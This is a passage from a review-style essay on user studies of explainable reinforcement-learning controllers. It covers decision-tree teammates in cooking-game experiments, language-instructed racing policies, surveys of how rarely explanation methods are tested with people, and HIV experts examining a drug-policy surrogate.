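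The answers in the table are for the apartment with three bathrooms. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms and one bedroom, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. Guessing the model's output may also have fixed a high number in their minds. The warning removed the difference, which is consistent with people missing the layout rather than being unable to judge it. In the third experiment, people considered each apartment on its own before seeing any model, which may have had the same effect as the warning.

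Both remedies could be tried with controllers. A clinician could write down a dose before seeing the controller's choice, or software could flag a patient unlike any in the training data. Flagging works only when the software can recognise that a state is unusual. When a controller acts several times a second, a person has no time to make a separate judgement.

The formula did help the researchers themselves find mistakes. They designed the test apartments by looking at the large weight on bathrooms and asking which layouts would cause errors because of it, and they note that this would have been much harder with a black box. This is an anecdote about experts, but it suggests that a readable model may be more useful for finding bad cases without time pressure than for judging a case as it arises. The experiments measured only how well people judged single cases.

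### Seeing a teammate's tree

A person who works alongside a controller needs to know what it will do in order to divide the work. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment in which people and a machine teammate shared a task in the building game *Minecraft*. It tested how explanations, and the amount of information people had about the teammate's policy, affected the team's performance. Participants needed at least 20 hours of experience with the game, to exclude anyone still learning the controls. The experiment therefore cannot show how explanations affect complete beginners, who must learn the task and how the teammate behaves at the same time.

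Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, cite this earlier work as evidence that trees make people more aware of what a teammate is doing. Their own study tested whether a tree also helps the team perform better and whether people can improve a teammate by editing its tree. The tree was the controller itself, not a surrogate.

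The task was a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soups for a shared score. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients scored more, which rewarded cooperation. Fifty people played four rounds in each kitchen, with ten people in each of five groups:

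- *Edit*: after each round, they could see the tree and change it.
- *Retrain*: after each round, the computer adjusted the tree to their play and showed them the result.
- *See*: they saw the tree, which stayed the same.
- *Hidden*: they played with that same tree but never saw it.
- *Network*: they played with a neural network trained alongside many different simulated partners.

The teammate behaved identically in the *see* and *hidden* conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of reading the tree. Seeing the tree gave no measurable advantage in either kitchen. People in the *hidden* group could learn about their teammate by playing with it, which made them a stronger baseline than people given a printed network.

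The result is still weak evidence about trees in general. With ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the original trees had two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. People could probably work out most of such a short rule from four rounds of play. Each leaf also gave probabilities for several actions, so even someone who read it perfectly could not be sure what the teammate would do next.

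### Editing the tree

Editing the tree had clearer effects. People could add questions to it, up to a depth of four, or change which actions the leaves favoured. For example, a player who kept waiting for tomatoes could add a question about whether the counter was empty and, if it was, have the teammate put a tomato there.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited the tree scored higher than people who only looked at it, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. In the kitchen with the barrier, editing brought no significant improvement. Scores there fell after the first round and recovered by the last. Paleja and colleagues interpret this as the team getting used to working together, but that is a guess based on ten people.

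The improvement is some evidence that people understood the tree well enough to change it usefully. Trial and error could have produced part of it, but each person had only three chances to edit the tree before the final round. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in the optional kitchen. Ratings of the editing tool also varied widely, with an average usability score of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some people may therefore have gained little from editing, despite the average benefit.

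The neural network had the best results overall, although its lead over the edited trees in the optional kitchen was not significant. It was also the stronger player to begin with, having scored 403 to the tree's 315 with simulated partners in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. The tree's readability did not make up for its weaker play, at least not within four rounds. All groups in the optional kitchen also scored far below the 408 that two computer players reached using a simple hand-written cooperative strategy.

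Editing a tree changes the controller's behaviour by itself only if the tree is the controller. Correcting a leaf of a surrogate changes the explanation but not the network. An engineer could retrain the network to match the corrected tree, but would then have to check whether it had learned the correction and whether anything else had changed. This is a practical argument for directly interpretable policies when people need to fix a controller as well as read it.

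### Instructing a policy in ordinary language

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) let people shape a controller without editing a diagram. Its 34 participants, 29 of whom reported minimal or no experience developing AI, taught a simulated racing car to drive. Half the participants only demonstrated good driving with a gamepad, while the other half could also give instructions such as "stay within the grey track".

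A language model turned the instructions into a small program that specified which quantities affected the steering, accelerator and brakes. The program's numerical weights came from the participant's demonstrations. After each change, the participant could watch the car drive and read an English summary of its strategy, then add or remove instructions.

On the track used for teaching, both groups' cars reached similar speeds, averaging about 50 on the study's scale, but the group that gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data. Its cars were also faster in new conditions, by about 8 points on unfamiliar tracks, 8 points from awkward starting positions, and 11 points when random errors disturbed the controls. Performance was worse when Zhu and colleagues had the language model design a program without the participants' instructions, so the laypeople's input improved on what the model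 did alone.

This is evidence that people without technical training can improve a controller by telling it what to do. The main experiment did not test what they learned from the summary, so it doesn't show whether they understood the result. Some participants clearly used the summary, though. For example, after one summary mentioned a quantity called "border", which indicated a sharp corner ahead, a participant wrote an instruction to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4.

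Participants were less good at judging what they had built. People who gave instructions did not have significantly higher expectations for their cars on unfamiliar tracks than the other group, although their cars were faster there. With 17 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in expectations.

The summary could also mislead someone auditing the car, because the language model writes it while designing the program, before training on the demonstrations sets the final weights. For example, the summary may describe the car as responding to the angle of the road, even if training later reduces the weight on that angle almost to zero and the car barely responds to it.

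### Objective measures for debugging and teamwork

These experiments measure such different things that their results are hard to compare. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes a common set of measures based on what people do, to use alongside ratings of confidence or satisfaction. It divides the uses of explanations into teamwork and debugging, which covers both checks before release and investigations after a failure.

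| Use | Measure | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | Predict one or more coming actions | Sometimes easy to guess, and says little about long-term behaviour |
| Debugging | Goal | Pick the controller's overall goal from a list | Requires training controllers with different goals |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | Say what the controller is trying to do over the next few steps | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
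| Debugging | Counterfactual | Say what would have to change for it to act differently | The smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Teamwork | Task completion | Work with the controller for a score | People can succeed without the explanation |
| Teamwork | Conflict | Avoid blocking or duplicating the controller's work | Difficult to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Answer or finish the task | Very noisy |

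Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation. Without this group, a high score may only mean that the task was easy.

Of the experiments described here, the 2024 cooking study fits these recommendations best. It used a controller, measured task completion, and compared people who saw a tree with people who did not see it. The experiments on apartment prices made a similar comparison and tested whether people could predict the model's output, but a price model, unlike a controller, does not act over time. The racing study measured how well the finished cars drove, which is a form of task completion, but its two groups trained their cars in different ways, so it cannot separate the effect of reading the strategy summary from that of giving instructions.

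The STL experiments used none of the measures on the list except time, which was recorded in 2024. Every participant saw a specification, so there was no group without an explanation, though random guessing and always answering "valid" provide rough baselines. The experiments still come closest to auditing, because none of the proposed measures requires participants to judge whether a controller goes wrong in any state it can reach. For example, a person could predict a driving controller's next action in 50 ordinary scenes, name its goal correctly, and still approve a car that drives into stationary traffic.

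The counterfactual measure could be adapted for this purpose by naming a dangerous outcome and asking participants for a state that leads to it, instead of asking what would make the controller do something else. For the highway tree, a researcher might ask when the car would fail to brake behind a stationary vehicle. If the car is at full speed, any gap of 30 metres or more would be a correct answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that trees suit counterfactual questions because people can mentally run a changed state through them. However, naming the outcome tells participants which danger to look for, and identifying the danger is much of what an auditor has to do alone.

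## Studies with domain experts, and surveys of how often they are asked

Domain experts are best placed to find a controller's faults, but most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers. Their answers are weak evidence of what an HIV specialist or a plant operator would notice.

Researchers seldom test explanations on specialists, and many don't test them on anyone. Estimates of the share of papers that include a test with people range from 0.7% to 23%, mainly because the surveys counted different things.

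### Why the estimates run from 0.7% to 23%

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) analysed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model, drawn from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% reported some quantitative test, and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers, which is 5% of the 312.

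Quantitative tests became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed near 20%. The quantitative tests include fidelity scores, which Nauta and colleagues classify under "output-completeness", meaning how well an explanation accounts for the model's output. They separate these from tests of whether the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Rudin drew the same distinction with her example of re-arrest predictions.

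The figure for controllers is almost identical. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning, or 23%. Those 55 works cover every kind of explanation, not just the 34 surrogates mentioned earlier. If experts took part as rarely as they did in the conference papers, about 13 of the 238 works would have involved experts.

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI". They then searched those titles and abstracts for phrases about human evaluation and read the 253 papers that matched. In 128 of them, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, the researchers had tested an explanation on people. Hurley and another co-author,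 Siu, also led the experiments on temporal-logic specifications.

| Survey | Papers counted | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers that introduce an explanation method | 22% |
| Saulières | 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning | 23% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

Part of the gap comes from which papers were counted. A paper that applies an existing explanation method to crop data would be among the 18,254 but not among the 312. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some papers in their total use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need broad testing with people, but they expect few such cases.

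The search phrases probably matter more. To count, an abstract had to contain a word such as "user" or "human" followed almost immediately by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 nurses" would have been left out unless it contained another matching phrase. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But an error of about thirtyfold would raise it to the 22% found in the conference papers, and a large error is plausible because the search omitted "user study", the most common name for such a test.

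The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Reading a random sample of the 18,001 unread papers would give a better estimate. If 10 papers in a sample of 200 included a test with people, the overall share would be nearly 6%.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the total. After setting aside 16 off-topic papers, they found that 46% of the remaining papers that used the language of human evaluation had not tested their explanations on anyone. Some of these papers claimed that their methods were explainable by design and so needed no test, a claim that is also easy to make about readable controllers. Others had only compared their output with labels supplied by people.

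Later papers also repeat these percentages in misleading ways. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) lists the 23% for domain experts next to the 22% for user studies, as if both were shares of all papers. A reader of that list would think almost one paper in four involved experts, but the share in that sample was one in twenty.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was a much larger effort. It aimed to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). One of its two problem areas was classification for intelligence analysts. The other was reinforcement learning for autonomous systems (DARPA, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*), which includes the kind of controller that surrogates are supposed to explain.

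Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, report that the teams measured users' understanding, trust and task performance, a broader set than a preference rating. The programme's 11 user studies had roughly 1,150 participants each on average. Few specialist professions could supply that many volunteers, so most participants were probably laypeople. Large samples can't make up for the ceiling effects described earlier, but a harder task with fewer, better-qualified participants might avoid them.

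### Small panels and leading questions

Even papers that report a test often don't make clear who took part. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as reporting one, 13 did not give the number of participants. Many left out the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Many recruited college students to judge explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists, and some had only two or three domain experts. The 2024 overview likewise reports that researchers often recruit stand-ins for the intended users through online panels. It classes only 7% of the studies it reviewed as driven by a particular field of application.

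Even a panel of two or three experts can be worth convening to find faults in a controller, because one expert who notices a fault is enough to expose it. If one expert in five would notice a certain fault, a panel of three has a 49% chance of including someone who notices it, and a panel of ten has an 89% chance. Experts with the same training may share blind spots, which would lower both figures. A panel of three is nearly useless for estimating how many experts can read a tree, since all three would succeed 5% of the time even if only 37% of such experts could read it.

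The questions put to participants can be as much of a problem as the numbers. According to Suh and colleagues, researchers in many papers asked people little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reproduces questions from medical studies, and several assume the benefit. For example, participants had to rate the statement "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". A clinician can agree with this and still be unable to say what the system will do next. Another study in the review tracked how people's trust changed over time depending on the AI's errors. This is more informative because trust should fall when the AI is wrong.

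### Three HIV researchers and a drug policy

One study did show experts a surrogate of a controller in their own field. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presented PolicyExplainer, an interface for asking questions about a policy. One of its examples is a neural network that chooses treatment for a simulated HIV patient. The state consists of six quantities: the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, the amount of free virus, and the strength of the immune response. At each decision, the network prescribes a protease inhibitor, a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, both or neither.

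PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree to the network's choices and uses the tree to answer three types of question:

- *Why this action?* It follows the path for the current state and merges repeated tests of the same quantity. If the path asks whether the virus count is below 500 and later whether it is at least 100 (invented numbers), the reader sees a single range, from 100 to 500.
- *Why not another action?* It finds the most similar state in which the network would choose the other action, and shows the rules for both states together.
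- *When does it take this action?* It shows the rules from the three leaves that cover the most states with that action.

Because the tests are merged and there are only six quantities, an explanation of one prescription never has more than six conditions, however deep the tree is. The path from the search-and-rescue mission had 32 conditions because it included a separate test for each room. The third type of question is less useful to an auditor because it covers only the three most common rules and would probably miss a dangerous prescription for an unusual patient.

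Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted their trees, letting them grow until they agreed with the policy in at least 99% of states. They argue that this does no harm because the tree has already seen every state. The tree has seen every state in their taxi example, which has exactly 500. The HIV example has 568 states, but far more combinations of cell and virus counts are possible. The 99% therefore doesn't show how often the tree and the network would agree about a patient whose counts fall between the recorded ones.

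Before consulting experts, the researchers tested PolicyExplainer on ten computer-science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. The students interpreted the taxi's decisions using both PolicyExplainer and an older system that explains policies in long sentences. They rated PolicyExplainer as much easier to understand, and on two of the three questions, every rating of it was better than every rating of the text. Students interpreted the explanation correctly in every trial they finished, whichever system they used, but some gave up on the text.

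The three experts were researchers in HIV and vaccinology with at least four years' experience and no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. Over several weeks, they discussed the policy with the team by email and video. In the working sessions, a visualisation specialist operated PolicyExplainer while the expert decided what to look at.

All three experts interpreted the explanations correctly and found the interface clear. Two valued the questions for making them consider alternatives, and one of them singled out "why not". Another expert suggested that the controller should adapt to a physician's response and that the screens needed more notes for people who don't know computer science. The sessions did not test whether the experts could predict a prescription or find a fault.

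Researchers have a specialist operate the tool because this makes it easier to hear how an expert reasons. It also spares the expert from navigating PolicyExplainer's eight linked panels, which a clinician would have to do alone. The study shows that three experts could make sense of explanations with help, but not that a doctor in a clinic could find the right panel and ask the right question.

The study also missed an opportunity to use the experts' knowledge. Doctors normally treat HIV with several drugs at once and without breaks, partly to prevent drug resistance. Two of this controller's four options are a single drug and a third is no drug, and none of its six inputs measures resistance. Anyone who treats HIV would have reason to object, but Mishra and colleagues report no comments that question a prescription. The experts may have accepted the example as a simplified exercise, or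 perhaps nobody asked them whether they would follow the controller's prescriptions.

### Clinicians' opinions of other systems

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* is about real medical controllers, which measure signals from a patient's nervous system and adjust the treatment in response. In interviews, clinicians asked for explanations that made clinical sense in the situation at hand, not for full transparency about the algorithm. They based their trust on whether the system's behaviour fitted clinical logic and patients' outcomes. They were giving opinions about what they would need, so the interviews can't show whether a readable model would meet that need.

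Two other medical studies deal with diagnosis rather than control. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) surveyed physicians about several types of explanation and then interviewed them. This is also evidence of what the physicians found useful, not of how well they could predict what the system would do.

In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, two neurologists and four radiologists commented on explanations of a system that detects dementia. The neurologists liked simplified explanations at the level of patient groups and wanted no more than three to five key facts at a time. The radiologists preferred text because their work consists of writing reports about regions of an image. With so few people, these differences may reflect personal taste, but they are a reason to doubt that experts share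 one favourite format, even within a single hospital.

A short path through a tree would fit within a limit of three to five facts, and most of PolicyExplainer's answers about a single prescription might too. A complete tree of depth three can have seven questions, which would be too many for the same doctors. Rudin's rule of thumb allows a tree of that size, so busy clinicians may want less information than people can manage in principle.

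### How knowledge of the field helps

Suppose a dosing tree contains the rule "if the virus count is high and the immune response is weak, give no drugs". A computer-science student can follow this rule without noticing anything wrong, but an HIV specialist would probably question it. The clinicians interviewed about neurotechnology similarly worried that a model might rely on statistical artefacts in its data instead of the disease itself, and so make predictions that are accurate on that data but clinically irrelevant.

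PolicyExplainer's warehouse example shows how a user's expectation can lead to a discovery. Mishra and colleagues trained a robot that could carry two boxes to carry only one, and did not tell participants. In their demonstration, a user sees the robot pass a box despite having room for it, and asks why. The answer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. All ten students found this example the most interesting because the robot behaved against their expectations, and said the explanations helped them make sense of it. The domain knowledge here was common sense about carrying boxes. An HIV specialist could use the same method on a prescription, but would first need an expectation about it.

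When an expert finds a strange rule in a surrogate, the mistake may be the controller's or the surrogate's. Nauta and colleagues make this point about explanations in general, citing earlier work by Gilpin. The difference matters a great deal if faults are rare. In an invented example, a network acts badly in 10 of 1,000 states, and its surrogate reproduces 6 of these bad actions. The surrogate has 95% fidelity, so it disagrees with the network in 50 states, and in 20 of those its action is bad but the network's is fine. An expert who recognised every bad action in the surrogate would flag 26 states, but the network would be at fault in only 6 of them, or 23%.

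False alarms are easy to deal with, because an engineer can look up the network's action in each flagged state. The four faults missing from the tree are harder to deal with, because even an expert with medical knowledge can't find them by reading the tree.

### How it hinders

An expert who knows the right reasons for an action may assume that the controller chose it for the same reasons. One of the HIV researchers looked at a map in which states with similar measurements lay close together and each colour stood for a treatment. The researcher concluded from the patches of colour that the controller had learned "giving same drugs to similar patients", which sounds like a clinical principle. But almost any policy would produce such patches unless it changed treatment with every small change in a measurement. Even a policy that gave all the sickest patients no drugs would produce them.

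One of the students made a similar inference about the taxi. The explanation for a move before the passenger was on board did not mention the destination, and the student concluded that the taxi thinks much as a person would. But the rule shows only which quantities the tree tested. These are single comments, and neither study measured how often people reason this way. They do fit the search-and-rescue result, where participants often assumed that any agent on a rescue mission would go to the victims first.

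The same risk applies to doctors if they trust a device because its behaviour fits clinical logic. They will tend to approve a surrogate whose rules look medically sensible, whether or not the network follows those rules. Most of the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment likewise approved a surrogate that left out race and gender, because they could apply their expertise only to what the surrogate showed them.

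Standard tests of explanations can reward the same error. Nauta and colleagues define "coherence" as how well an explanation fits background knowledge and common belief, and they list a test that compares the explanation with the one specialists would expect. Papers measured coherence and output-completeness, which includes fidelity, more often than any other property. The misleading bail surrogates would have scored well on both, but an accurate explanation of a faulty controller should look wrong to a specialist and would score lower on coherence.

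Some researchers conclude that explanations should be tested without human participants. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that user studies are biased towards simple explanations close to what users already expect, and against those that follow the network more closely. The argument is sound when participants rate how good an explanation looks, but much weaker when they have to predict what the controller will do. In that case, a plausible but false explanation will lead to wrong answers whenever the controller does something unexpected.

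Suh and colleagues warn that domain experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped create. But they cite the 2023 experiment on temporal logic, where the experts were specialists in formal methods. That experiment is good evidence that knowing a notation doesn't prevent overconfidence, but weaker evidence about how a nurse or pilot would judge a controller in their own field.

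### From students and online workers to experts

Results about following a tree probably apply fairly well to experts. Comparing a number with a threshold takes no medical knowledge, and both the students and the HIV researchers interpreted PolicyExplainer's rules correctly. Slack and colleagues found that people make more mistakes on longer paths. Nurses should too, although their error rate could be higher or lower than that of online workers.

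Results from computer-science students need more caution, because these students know what a decision tree is but may know nothing about the disease, which makes them almost the opposite of domain experts. In the highway study, trees seemed to help mainly the participants with computing experience. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a tree that works well for graduate students could be less useful to the clinicians it was built for.

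Experts and laypeople differ in how well they can predict the controller's actions before they see the surrogate. Suppose a layperson can predict 40% of the actions unaided and an experienced operator can predict 85% (invented figures). If both read a surrogate with 80% fidelity perfectly and always follow it, the layperson's score doubles to 80%, while the operator's drops from 85% to 80%. The operator would do better to follow the surrogate only in unfamiliar situations, but that requires knowing where it is reliable. A surrogate can therefore pass a test with online workers and still make experts worse at predicting the controller's actions.

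The results of the highway experiment apply only partly to domain experts. Its participants had expectations about the car before they saw an explanation, as operators would. But a specialist's knowledge of sedation or power grids is deeper than everyday knowledge of traffic and includes rare emergencies.

Results about finding faults carry over least from students to experts. For a person to catch a fault by reading a surrogate, the surrogate must show the fault, and the person must read the relevant rule correctly and recognise the action as bad. If these steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. In the earlier example, the tree showed 60% of the network's faults. An expert who reads 90% of rules correctly and recognises 80% of bad actions would catch 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43% of the faults. A student who reads equally well but recognises only 10% of bad actions would catch about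 5%. An experiment with students would therefore make the tree look almost worthless for auditing, although most of the shortfall would come from the choice of participants.

Studies with students can also overestimate how well experts would do. If researchers give students a list of forbidden actions, the students may do better than an expert without one, but their score would measure only how well people can check a tree against known dangers.
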